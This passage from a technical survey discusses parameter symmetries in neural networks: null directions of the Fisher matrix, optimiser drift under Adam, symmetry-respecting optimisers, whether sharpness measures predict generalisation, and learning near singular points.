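If the null directions come from known symmetries, projection stops the drift. Put their tangent vectors into the columns of a matrix V and replace the step u by

u − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀu,

which is its horizontal part. (If the columns are not independent, drop the extra ones.) This doesn't change the first-order effect on the predictions, because it removes only null directions. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the rescaling directions of different units are perpendicular, so the projection takes one dot product per unit. In deeper networks, neighbouring layers share weights, and we have to solve a small linear system.

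The projection is computed from the architecture, not from an estimate of F, so sampling noise cannot affect it. It does not remove directions that are null only on the data. To remove those, we have to decide which small eigenvalues of the estimated F count as zero.

The quantum natural gradient has the same problem. It uses the quantum Fisher matrix, which people estimate from repeated measurements of a circuit. Chen (2026), in *Statistical Symmetry Release for Equivariant Quantum Learning*, notes that if a non-null direction has an eigenvalue close to the measurement noise, we can't tell it from an exact null direction using the estimated matrix alone. Chen's method uses a quotient natural gradient with a rule for discarding small eigenvalues. If the smallest remaining eigenvalue is below the noise, the method reports the case as ambiguous.

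### Block approximations and K-FAC

F is too large to store for most networks, so practical methods approximate it. K-FAC, by Martens and Grosse (2015), usually keeps one block per layer and sets the entries that link different layers to zero. It approximates each block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. One is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and the other is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p with respect to the layer's outputs.

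A null direction within a single layer can remain null under this approximation. If a pixel is always blank, its row in the first matrix is zero, so changes to its weights remain null. In the last layer of a softmax classifier, the entries of g sum to zero, so the all-ones vector is a null direction of the second matrix and the softmax shifts remain null. But rescaling a ReLU unit or mixing the queries and keys of an attention head changes two layers at once. If these layers are in separate blocks, the approximation drops the terms that link the two changes, and the direction is generally no longer null.

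In the a·w model, the diagonal blocks of the Fisher matrix are w² and a², and the block-diagonal step is r(1/w, 1/a). To first order, this step changes the slope by 2r, twice as much as the natural gradient does, because each weight's update corrects the whole error as if the other weight were fixed. The step's dot product with the null direction (a, −w) is r(a² − w²)/(aw), so the step has a component along that direction unless a and w have equal magnitude.

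Despite this null component, equivalent weights remain equivalent after the block step, because the step changes both weights by the same percentage. *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* proves a more general result for K-FAC, whose updates are invariant under affine transformations of a layer's activations, including rescaling a unit. Damping each block breaks this invariance. With λ = 0.1, the effect on the slope is 1.82r at (1, 1) but 1.09r at the equivalent weights (10, 0.1).

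The table shows the slope after one step with η = 1, starting from slope 1 with a target of 3.

| Step | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 4 | 3.0004 |
| Damped, λ = 1 | 2.78 | 2.98 |
| Damped with the invariant matrix M, λ = 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Equal percentage changes | 4 | 4 |
| Separate blocks, no damping | 9 | 9 |
| Only a changes | 3 | 3 |

Ay explains when a block structure is exact. Suppose each hidden unit is random, with a distribution that depends on its own parameters and on the units that feed into it. The Fisher matrix for all the units, hidden and visible, then has one block per unit and zeros elsewhere. In the a·w model, for instance, if we could observe the hidden value with some noise, we could estimate a and w separately, and no direction would be null. The Fisher matrix for the visible units alone describes the network's predictions, but it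 generally lacks this block structure. Ay looks for conditions under which the two matrices give the same natural gradient, and suggests extending the model with an auxiliary network that infers the hidden values.

### Gradient descent on symmetric losses

Plain gradient descent doesn't use F, but its speed still depends on the choice of equivalent weights. Under gradient flow, the weights of the a·w model change at the rates −rw and −ra. The rate of change of a² − w² is then

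2a(−rw) − 2w(−ra) = 0,

so this difference keeps its initial value c throughout training. The slope changes at the rate

−r(a² + w²) = −r√(c² + 4s²).

The speed of learning therefore depends on the initial imbalance between the weights. With a target slope of 3 and an initial slope of 1, gradient flow reaches a slope of 2.97 in time 0.88 from (1, 1) and in time 0.042 from (10, 0.1).

The advantage of lopsided weights would largely disappear if each model used its own best learning rate. Gradient descent with finite steps is stable near the target only if η(a² + w²) is less than 2, which allows η up to 0.33 on the balanced path but only 0.02 on the lopsided one. All units in a network usually share one learning rate, so a few lopsided units can require a lower rate, which slows the rest.

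For a ReLU unit, the conserved quantity is ‖w‖² + b² − ‖v‖², because half its rate of change is the dot product of the velocity and the null direction (w, b, −v), which is zero. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) credits Kunin and colleagues (2021) with linking network symmetries to conservation laws like those that Noether's theorem gives in physics. With finite steps, the quantity is only approximately conserved. In the a·w model, a gradient step multiplies a² − w² by 1 − η²r², which slowly brings the magnitudes of the weights closer together while r is not zero.

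*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Miyagawa, 2026) describes stochastic gradient descent directly on the quotient. Each step consists of a projected gradient, projected noise and a remainder of order η². The result assumes that the projected gradient and noise depend only on the point in the quotient, and Miyagawa notes that ReLU networks don't satisfy this automatically. The a·w model doesn't either, because a gradient step changes its slope in proportion to a² + w². With the pseudo-inverse natural gradient, the projected gradient does satisfy the assumption.

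### Does gradient descent waste effort on symmetries?

*Directions That Don't Drift* proves that the gradient has no component along an orbit, because the loss is constant there. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues, who write that gradient steps in overparameterised models "wander aimlessly through flat, degenerate valleys". Removing the null directions therefore can't make training more efficient by preventing such wandering.

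The paper also measured the fraction of the gradient along the shared rotations of the query and key matrices in a small attention model. It was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding. For a random vector at the same weights, the fraction was 0.35, so the zero comes from the loss rather than the measurement method.

The same holds for directions that are null only on the training data. Only weight decay or the curvature of finite steps can make gradient descent move along an orbit.

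### Why Adam drifts

Adam and its variant AdamW, the most common optimisers for transformers, divide each coordinate of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. On the first step, this leaves essentially only the sign of each coordinate. In the a·w model, if the slope is too small, Adam's first step is η(1, 1) for any positive weights. This step is perpendicular to the null direction at weights (1, 1), but at (10, 0.1) its component along the null direction is about 70% of its length, even though the gradient has no component in that direction.

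Adam's step also changes the slope by different amounts at equivalent weights. When a is multiplied by 10 and w is divided by 10, the step in a should become 10 times larger and the step in w 10 times smaller, but Adam keeps both steps the same. To first order, the slope therefore rises by 2η from (a, w) = (1, 1) and by 10.1η from (10, 0.1).

Shirodkar states that Adam's scaling commutes with a symmetry only if the symmetry permutes coordinates. Rotations, for example, generally do not commute with it, because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring the coordinates after a rotation gives a different result from squaring them before it.

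*Directions That Don't Drift* tested this on a loss that does not change when the space of token vectors is rotated. It ran each optimiser for 15 steps from the original weights and from rotated ones, then compared the results after accounting for the rotation. The largest difference was 1.8 with AdamW, as big as the weights, and about 10⁻¹⁵ with gradient descent restricted to matrices with orthonormal columns. A version of Adam with the same restriction gave 0.41 when it scaled each entry separately and about 10⁻¹⁵ when it used a single scale for each matrix.

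Using one scale per matrix, which treats rotated problems alike, did not improve the trained model. Over 12 seeds on an image task, it reached 42.90% accuracy, compared with 43.09% for separate scales, a difference well within the noise.

### An optimiser that respects the symmetries

Shirodkar builds a version of Adam, called DDCAdam, that treats all equivalent weights alike. It uses a metric on the weights that the symmetries preserve, and each step has three parts:

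1. Split the gradient into a vertical part along the orbit and a horizontal part.
2. Scale the horizontal part coordinate by coordinate, as Adam does. The scaling can tilt it back towards the orbit, so project it onto the horizontal directions again.
3. Reduce the vertical part to one number per symmetry direction and scale that number, or set it to zero.

Under continuous training, the path on the quotient is the same whichever of the equivalent weights we start from, but finite steps introduce small errors.

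For ReLU rescaling, the method uses the logarithms of the weights' lengths, so multiplying by a factor becomes adding a constant. Attention heads are harder to handle because rotations mix coordinates. Using a single scale per head is exactly invariant but coarse. The version Shirodkar uses in practice scales along the eigenvectors of W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K, which rotate with the weights, but it is only approximately invariant. Both versions handle rotations of a head but not the other invertible mixings. For heads of size 64, rotations account for 2,016 of the 4,096 query–key directions.

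The first experiment measured drift along the softmax shifts in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Plain stochastic gradient descent left the last layer's component along these shifts at its initial size, as the theory predicts. AdamW increased it by 19% over 8,000 steps, while DDCAdam with no vertical updates kept it fixed. The rest of the last layer ended up the same size with DDCAdam as with AdamW, so the drift did no visible harm in this case.

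Penalising the drift with the Z-loss made it worse. The shift component grew to seven times its initial size with the penalty and three times without it. The Z-loss is a common penalty on the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It gives the loss a small but steady slope along the shift direction, and Adam scales this slope up to a full-sized step.

The larger experiments found differences in performance:

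| Task | Measure | With symmetries respected | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer language model, trained far past the point of fit | validation loss minus training loss | 0.67 | 5.88 (AdamW) |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet-100 | validation loss | 1.71 | 2.12 (AdamW) |
| 24-layer transformer on modular arithmetic | runs that learned to generalise | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 (Muon) |

The language model was trained repeatedly on the same 10 million tokens, so the experiment tested resistance to overfitting rather than ordinary pretraining. The vision transformers differed in loss but had about the same accuracy. Both comparisons used three seeds.

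Muon, the baseline in the 24-layer experiment, replaces each update matrix with UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the matrix's singular value decomposition. Rotating a head before this step gives the same result as rotating it afterward, but this isn't true of rescaling individual units. Shirodkar's version for Muon therefore handles only the rotations and the softmax shifts.

Weight decay complicates the Muon results. Shirodkar found that the symmetry-respecting version shrinks the weights more than plain Muon does at the same nominal weight decay. A one-layer transformer learned to generalise after 4,160 steps with the symmetry-respecting version and 5,080 with plain Muon. Raising plain Muon's weight decay to match reduced its time to 4,120 steps, so the whole speed-up came from weight decay. In other runs with matched weight decay, plain Muon succeeded on at most about one seed in three and the symmetry-respecting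 version on all three, which suggests that the projection makes training more reliable. The 24-layer comparison used the same nominal weight decay for both, so it can't separate the effect of the projection from that of weight decay.

Using the right symmetry also mattered. In an 8-layer transformer with rotary position embeddings, accuracy was 97.7% with a version for only the rotations that these embeddings allow, 95.5% with a version for all rotations of the head, and 86.7% with plain Muon.

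After we remove the symmetry directions, we still have to choose how weight decay acts on what remains. In a network whose only hidden layer was essential to the task, Shirodkar applied weight decay either to the combined scale of each unit's weights or to the logarithm of that scale, neither of which moved the weights along the symmetry directions. Decay on the scale reached an equilibrium and the network kept its full accuracy, but decay on the logarithm drove the scale towards zero until the network did no better than chance.

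## Does removing symmetries change what flatness says about generalisation?

A network generalises well if it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. One long-standing idea is that generalisation depends on the shape of the training loss around the weights where training stops. If the weights move a little, the loss stays low at a flat minimum but rises steeply at a sharp one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better, because their weights need less precision and so have a shorter description. Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that training with large batches tends to end in sharper minima than training with small ones.

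Most measures of sharpness start from the Hessian ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a small step δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀ(∇²L)δ. If δ is random with variance ρ² in each weight, the average rise is ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian. The worst step of length ρ raises the loss by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue.

### When the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix

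By the chain rule, the Hessian on N training examples has two parts:

∇²L = (1/N) Σ JᵀHJ + (1/N) Σ Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ.

The outer sums run over the examples, and rₖ is the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the output zₖ. For Gaussian and softmax outputs, the first part is the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. If the loss is half the squared error, rₖ is the prediction minus the target, so the second part vanishes at a perfect fit and the Hessian then equals the Fisher matrix.

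With softmax and the log loss, rₖ is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. If the same input occurs with different labels, rₖ averages to zero when the predictions match the label frequencies, and the two matrices are again equal. If every input has a single label, rₖ reaches zero only in the limit of infinite logits, where the Fisher matrix is also zero.

At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian of the a·w model is a² + w². This is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at the equivalent setting (10, 0.1).

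### The same function can look as sharp as we like

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this observation into a general objection. If we multiply the first-layer weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer by a positive number α and divide the second-layer weights by α, the predictions stay the same, but the first layer's block of the Hessian is divided by α² and the second layer's is multiplied by α². A nonzero Hessian at a minimum has at least one positive diagonal entry, and its largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any diagonal entry. So we can raise the largest eigenvalue above any number by making α very large or very small, without changing the test error.

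They also considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. This volume is infinite for every minimum in which neither layer is zero, so by this measure all such minima are equally flat. In the a·w model, for example, the region contains a strip of infinite area along a hyperbola.

The objection proves that sharp minima that generalise well exist, but not that training finds them. For instance, gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 is stable only where the largest eigenvalue is below 20, so it cannot settle at (10, 0.1). Among networks trained in similar ways, the sharpness of the weights might still carry some information about the function, though we can't treat it as a property of the function.

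### Transforming the metric along with the Hessian

In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig reply that the trouble comes from a metric that people use without writing it down. Taking the trace of the Hessian assumes that a unit step in every weight has length one. If G is the metric, they propose measuring sharpness by the trace, determinant or eigenvalues of

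G⁻¹∇²L.

Let J now be the Jacobian of a change of coordinates. At a minimum of the loss, G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ and the Hessian ∇²L becomes J⁻ᵀ(∇²L)J⁻¹, so G⁻¹∇²L becomes J(G⁻¹∇²L)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. For example, in the model f = wx, using u = 1000w as the parameter divides both the Hessian and the metric by a million, so their ratio stays the same. The eigenvalues are unchanged for any metric transformed this way, including the Euclidean one, so invariance is no reason to prefer the Fisher metric.

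The reply covers changes of coordinates and leaves symmetries to future work. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes the weights themselves, not just the coordinates used to describe them. If G is the identity at both settings, the traces are still 2 and 100.01. To get the same trace at both settings, we need a metric that the symmetry preserves, such as da²/a² + dw²/w², which measures relative changes. The trace is then 2s² for all equivalent weights.

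*Sharpness-Aware Teleportation on Riemannian Manifolds* (Truong, Pham and colleagues, 2023) removes the ambiguity differently, by defining the sharpness of an orbit as the lowest sharpness of any setting on it. In the a·w model, the lowest value of a² + w² for a given slope s is 2|s|, at balanced weights. The paper's training method first moves the weights along the orbit to reduce sharpness, then takes a step that lowers the worst loss nearby. The paper reports better results than sharpness-aware minimisation, a popular method that takes only the second kind of step.

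The table compares the measures at three settings, each of which fits its own data perfectly.

| Measure of sharpness | (1, 1), slope 1 | (10, 0.1), slope 1 | (2, 2), slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean trace | 2 | 100.01 | 8 |
| Trace in the relative metric | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Lowest Euclidean trace on the orbit | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Trace in the Fisher metric on slopes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three measures all respect the symmetry, but they disagree about how much sharper the steeper function is, or whether it is sharper at all. Multiplying a metric on the quotient by any smooth positive function c gives another valid metric, and the trace at each minimum is divided by the value of c there. We can therefore rank the solutions in any order by choosing c. Dinh and colleagues' objection also applies on the quotient, because the ranking now depends on the choice of metric instead of the choice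 of weights.

### If the metric is the Fisher metric

The Fisher metric depends only on the predictions, so it seems the natural choice for measuring flatness. At a perfect fit with squared error, though, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. On a quotient of dimension r where the metric is invertible, G⁻¹∇²L is therefore the r×r identity matrix, and its trace is r. If we keep the original weights and use the pseudo-inverse, the trace is the rank of F.

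If a network has more parameters than training outputs, the rank usually equals the number of training outputs. A regression network with ten outputs that fits 1,000 examples perfectly therefore has a trace of 10,000 at every solution where the rows of its Jacobian are independent. The rank can be lower at some solutions, for example if many ReLU units are dead, but the trace is still only the number of independent directions that affect the outputs and does not measure how steeply the loss rises.

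*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes this trace as a measure of sharpness. Its theory assumes that at every minimum the training loss is zero and the Fisher matrix is positive definite. Wherever the Hessian equals a positive definite Fisher matrix, the measure is the number of parameters. The two assumptions also contradict each other for the log loss when the Fisher matrix is computed on the training inputs, because that matrix is zero when the training loss is zero.

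They also derive a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. They conclude from it that flatter minima generalise better, but sharpness is in the denominator, so the printed bound gets smaller as sharpness rises.

Ahmed and colleagues report that the measure follows test performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the Euclidean trace does. They computed it from the diagonal entries of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, with damping. If the two matrices were equal and there were no damping, this version would count the parameters with nonzero entries. Differences between networks must therefore come from an imperfect fit, the damping or errors in the estimates. Any of these could be related to generalisation, but none is the curvature that the theory describes.

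Dong and Cheng encountered the same limitation with their quadratic networks, which compute xᵀQx. They trained a network to almost zero error and made equivalent copies by reordering and rescaling its units. Rescaling changed the Hessian with respect to the weights, most visibly its small eigenvalues, but the Hessian with respect to the entries of Q stayed the same because all the copies have the same Q. With squared error, the loss is quadratic in Q, so the Hessian with respect to Q is the same even for networks that compute different functions.

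The next experiment used classification with the logistic loss, whose Hessian does vary with Q. It started from a partly trained network, made small changes to it, and measured how fast gradient descent then reduced the loss. The trace, the overall size and the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian for Q tracked this speed well. The condition number of the Hessian for the weights, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, did not. Part of this difference may arise because the first three measure size, while the condition number is a ratio. Equivalent copies of the network, made by mild rescaling, also learned at nearly the same speed, but strong rescaling changes the speed of gradient descent a great deal, as the a·w model shows. The experiments did not test generalisation.

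### Does stable training lead to flat solutions?

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) takes any fixed metric on the quotient and defines "quotient flatness" as the trace of the loss Hessian in that metric. Despite the name, larger values mean sharper minima. When the loss is half the squared error and the network fits the training data perfectly, quotient flatness equals the average of ‖gᵢ‖² over the training examples, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i, computed on the quotient.

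The main theorem says that if stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at such a minimum, the quotient flatness is at most 2B/η. The proof follows a small displacement ξ from the minimum. One step changes it to (I − ηA)ξ, where A is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the batch. Stability means that the average squared length of ξ does not grow, whatever its direction. Adding up this condition over a set of perpendicular directions gives

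η E[tr A²] ≤ 2 E[tr A].

The term E[tr A] on the right is the quotient flatness, T. The term E[tr A²] on the left is at least T²/B, because the average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ is at least the square of the average of ‖gᵢ‖². So ηT²/B ≤ 2T, and T is at most 2B/η.

To test the bound, Miyagawa trained a ReLU network with 10 hidden neurons and four inputs on 25 examples until the loss was below 10⁻⁷, then checked stability for 27 combinations of nine learning rates and three batch sizes. The 11 stable combinations all met the bound. The theorem guarantees this result, so the test checks the calculation more than it provides evidence about training.

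Whether the bound limits a solution's slope depends on the metric. In the a·w model with the Fisher metric, T is always 1, so the theorem limits only the learning rate, which can be at most 2B. With the relative metric, T = 2s², so the slope s can be at most √(B/η) in size, which is 10 for B = 1 and η = 0.01.

The theorem also describes gradient descent on the quotient, where each step uses the quotient's metric. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent uses the Euclidean metric on the weights, and the same proof then gives a² + w² ≤ 2B/η. Since 2|s| ≤ a² + w², the size of the slope, |s|, is at most B/η, or 100 in the example. Ordinary training therefore favours some functions over others in this model, and we can show this without choosing a metric on the quotient.

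A second theorem connects quotient flatness to the error on new data. Its first step is a limit on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs:

average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ K·T.

The constant K depends on the size of the first-layer weights, the smallest input and the metric. Doubling the metric halves T but also doubles the part of K that converts quotient gradients into weight gradients, so only the product of K and T is meaningful.

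The next step assumes that most new inputs lie within a distance ε of a training input, that the network is linear within that distance, and that the true function changes at a rate of at most L. The squared error on new data is then at most about 2ε²(KT + L²), plus a term for inputs further away. A low T therefore helps only if the training inputs cover the data closely. Miyagawa notes that this requirement is restrictive for high-dimensional data that are spread out.

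All 28 trained networks in the second test met this bound, but every test input was deliberately chosen to be within 0.15 of a training input. The errors were also far below the bound, so the test doesn't show whether networks with a lower T generalise better.

### Geodesic sharpness in transformers

da Silva and colleagues tested that question on large trained models. They started from adaptive sharpness, a measure by Kwon and colleagues (2021) that looks for the largest rise in the loss when each weight moves by a limited fraction of its own size. It copes with the rescaling of individual units, but Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that it has no consistent relationship with generalisation in transformers.

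The attention symmetries are a possible explanation because they mix the columns of a matrix. Adaptive sharpness does not perturb a weight of exactly zero, but mixing the columns can make that weight nonzero without changing the function, and it can then be perturbed. Da Silva and colleagues point out that the symmetries make half the weights redundant in a layer with one head as wide as the layer. With many narrow heads the share is much smaller, and in GPT-2 small it is one twenty-fourth of the attention weights.

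They divide by all invertible mixings of queries with keys and of values with outputs. For a pair of matrices A and B that matter only through ABᵀ, they use two metrics that the mixings preserve. One is the relative metric for matrix factors, tr((AᵀA)⁻¹dAᵀdA) plus the same expression for B. The other, which they call the mixed metric, is

tr((BᵀB)dAᵀdA) + tr((AᵀA)dBᵀdB).

The first term of the mixed metric is the squared size of (dA)Bᵀ, the change in the product when only A moves. The second is the squared size of A(dB)ᵀ, the change when only B moves.

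Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in the loss along geodesics that start in a horizontal direction with length at most ρ. In the a·w model with the relative metric, such a geodesic multiplies both weights by the same factor eᵗ, so it never leaves the quadrant. For attention matrices they know of no exact formula, so they replace each geodesic with a second-order approximation,

θ + ξ − ½Γ(ξ, ξ),

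where ξ is the starting direction and Γ contains the Christoffel symbols of the metric. For the rescaling symmetry, dropping the last term gives adaptive sharpness. They search for the worst ξ by gradient ascent, and use adaptive sharpness for all the weights outside attention.

They compared the measures on three groups of models:

- 50 "diagonal" linear networks, which compute Σ aᵢwᵢxᵢ, trained on a regression task with 200 inputs, of which 90% have no effect on the true output;
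- 72 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings;
- 35 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

The table shows Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap, except for the diagonal networks, where the test loss replaces the gap. If we pick two models at random, τ is the probability that the sharper one has the larger gap minus the probability that it has the smaller gap.

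| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness has the stronger correlation in every row, but in the first two rows the sign is the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. On ImageNet, the sharper model had the smaller generalisation gap in about 85% of pairs, whereas on MNLI the flatter model did in 64% or 69% of pairs, depending on the metric.

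The MNLI result is also the least certain. With 35 models, τ would typically vary by about 0.12 around zero if there were no relationship. The generalisation gaps all lie between about 0.102 and 0.108. The relative metric needs a small constant to keep AᵀA safely invertible, and τ ranged from 0.21 to 0.28 across four values of this constant. On ImageNet the correlation is far too strong to be chance, but the models differ in their training settings, and those settings may affect both sharpness and the generalisation gap.

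Da Silva and colleagues also tested the method on MNLI with parts removed. Without the second-order term, τ fell from 0.28 to 0.22 with the relative metric and from 0.38 to 0.24 with the mixed one. Without the symmetry-respecting measure of ξ's length, τ fell to −0.15 and 0.01 respectively. Most of the improvement therefore comes from respecting the symmetries when measuring steps, and less from following curved paths.

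They think the changing sign limits the measure's use for prediction. To pick the better of two models on a new task, we would first have to know whether the sharper or the flatter one is likely to generalise better on that task.

Evidence on other invariant measures is also mixed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that Petzka and colleagues (2021) found that "relative flatness", which does not change when layers or neurons are rescaled, had one of the strongest correlations with small generalisation gaps. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) found no significant correlation for relative flatness, but it studied how networks compress their inputs, not the generalisation gap.

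### Why the sign can change

The diagonal networks may show one reason why the best solutions can be sharp. When the inputs are uncorrelated and the fit is perfect, da Silva and colleagues show that sharpness in the relative metric is proportional to the largest squared slope, max(aᵢwᵢ)². They note that this quantity is useful when the true function uses many inputs. In their experiment, the true function used few inputs, so the best solutions had a few large slopes and many close to zero. The large slopes made these solutions sharp.

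Suppose a diagonal network has two inputs and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The slopes (1, 1) and (1.9, 0.1) both fit it perfectly. In the relative metric, the trace of the Hessian is twice the sum of the squared slopes, which is 4 for (1, 1) and 7.24 for (1.9, 0.1). If the true slopes are (1, 1), the flatter solution is correct. If they are (2, 0), the average squared error on new inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries is 2 for the flatter solution and 0.02 for the sharper one.

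The training example is the same in both cases, and so is every quantity we can compute from it and the weights. To decide whether to prefer the flatter solution, we need to know something about the task, such as whether the output is likely to depend on many inputs or only a few.

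## What happens where the quotient is not smooth?

Dividing by symmetries gives a proper metric only where the symmetries account for every null direction. They do not at singular points, where the rank of F drops. This happens when a hidden unit has zero outgoing weights, two units coincide, or a matrix factor loses rank.

A single unit v·tanh(w·x) with ten inputs has 11 parameters. At typical weights, F is invertible. Where v = 0, the incoming weights have no effect, so F has ten null directions. Where w = 0, only changes to v have no effect, so F has one null direction. Where both are zero, all 11 directions are null.

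No group can remove these null directions everywhere. The tangent vectors of a symmetry group vary smoothly, so vectors that are independent at θ stay independent nearby, and orbits near θ have at least the dimension of the orbit through θ. The rank of F near θ is also at least its rank at θ, so nearby null spaces are at most as large as the one at θ. Suppose the group accounts for every null direction at the nearby settings, and the rank drops at θ. Then the null space is larger at θ than nearby but the orbit is not, so the group does not account for every null direction at θ. In the a·w model, the orbit's dimension falls from 1 to 0 at the origin and the number of null directions rises from 1 to 2. A larger group would not help, because it would also merge nearby settings that compute different functions.

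We can still merge equivalent parameter settings without using a group, as Amari and colleagues do for the tanh unit. All the settings with v = 0 or w = 0 become one point, and the rest of the space forms two pieces that meet only there. The result is a cone, and the curvature of such cones can diverge at the tip.

### Learning near a singular point

Suppose the a·w model has a target slope of 3. The gradient is zero at the origin, so training cannot start there. Starting from balanced weights near the origin, gradient flow changes the slope s at the rate 2s(3 − s). It reaches s = 1.5 in time 1.7 from s = 0.0001 and in time 3.3 from s = 10⁻⁸. Under the pseudo-inverse natural gradient, the rate is 3 − s, and the time is 0.69 from either starting point.

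Two coinciding units can delay training for longer. Amari and colleagues consider a network v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) that learns from a teacher with two different hidden units. Let v̄φ(w̄·x) be the best single-unit approximation to the teacher. The network computes this function whenever w₁ = w₂ = w̄ and v₁ + v₂ = v̄. These settings form a line, and the gradient is zero everywhere on it. The derivatives of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are v₁g and v₂g for the same vector g, and g is zero because w̄ is optimal for a single unit.

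Fukumizu and Amari calculated in 2000 whether such a line attracts the weights. Choose any direction d, and move the units apart along the null direction for duplicate units, w₁ by v₂td and w₂ by −v₁td. The loss changes by

½t² · v₁v₂ · v̄ · E[ rφ″(w̄·x)(d·x)² ],

where r is the output minus the target. The average is the same everywhere on the line, so the change in the loss switches sign where v₁ or v₂ passes through zero. If v̄ times the average is positive for every d, the part of the line where v₁ and v₂ have the same sign attracts the weights, and the rest repels them.

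Once the weights reach the attracting part of the line, only noise moves them along it. They can escape when they pass one of its ends, and until then the loss barely changes, which is called a plateau. A higher learning rate may not help, because weights that leave the line can return to it. In simulations by Inoue and colleagues (2003), the two units first approached the best single unit and then separated.

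To study the natural gradient, Amari and colleagues use a Gaussian with three outputs and mean (ξ, ξcos θ, ξsin θ). This is a cone with its tip at ξ = 0, and its Fisher matrix is diag(2, ξ²). If the true parameters are ξ = 1 and θ = 0, gradient flow follows

dξ/dt = 1 + cos θ − 2ξ,  dθ/dt = −ξ sin θ.

Under ordinary gradient descent, when ξ is small, it settles quickly while θ barely changes. At θ = 150°, for example, ξ settles at 0.067, and θ then falls by 0.033 per unit of time. The natural gradient divides the rate for θ by ξ², which raises it to 7.5. In simulations of this cone, of a one-unit network and of a mixture of two Gaussians, ordinary gradient descent had plateaus and the natural gradient did not.

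Those models had two free parameters each, and the simulations used average gradients and an undamped Fisher matrix. Damping weakens the effect most near the tip, where it is most needed. With a damping of 0.1, the rate for θ is ξ sin θ/(ξ² + 0.1), which is 0.32 in the example and goes to zero at the tip. Learning from single examples is also harder, because θ jumps about near the tip. The noise in the gradient for θ is proportional to ξ, and dividing by ξ² makes it proportional to 1/ξ.

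Learning is also slow when the optimum is itself a singular point. For a mixture of two Gaussians with weights v and 1 − v and means a distance u apart, Amari and colleagues find that if the data come from a single Gaussian, u shrinks at a rate proportional to v²(1 − v)²u³. Late in training, u falls like 1/√t, so making u ten times smaller requires training for 100 times as long. In the a·w model with balanced weights and a target slope of zero, the weights also shrink at a rate proportional to their cube. Natural gradient flow instead reduces this model's slope exponentially.

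### Polynomial networks

Singular points also exist in networks that have no continuous symmetries. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2026) studies networks whose activation is a sufficiently generic polynomial. Such activations generally don't allow rescaling. For example, doubling s in s + s² doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The paper proves that almost every function a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) can represent comes from only finitely many parameter settings. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of its input, almost every function comes from exactly one setting.

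The spaces of functions still have singular points, which come from sparse subnetworks that use only part of the full network. The paper describes these points completely for convolutional networks and partly for multilayer perceptrons.

For multilayer perceptrons, the paper proves that these singularities often correspond to critical points of the squared loss. This agrees with the analysis of the two-unit network, and the paper offers it as a geometric explanation of why multilayer perceptrons tend towards sparse solutions. The result does not hold for convolutional networks. A singularity in the function space is therefore not enough to cause a plateau, and the account that Amari and colleagues based on small perceptrons and mixtures does not apply to every architecture.

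### Volume near an optimum

At a singular point, the second-order approximation to the KL divergence leaves out too much. Singular learning theory instead measures how much of parameter space lies close to the optimum. Let K(θ) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near an optimum θ* with K(θ) < ε. Watanabe showed that, as ε goes to zero,

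V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is a rational number and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ for the neighbourhood of a single optimum, whereas Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole parameter space. When m = 1, specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time a small ε is halved. A lower λ means more nearby weights are almost as good as the optimum.

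In a regular model with D parameters, K is quadratic near the optimum. The region K < ε is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = D/2 and m = 1. For two parameters, λ = 1.

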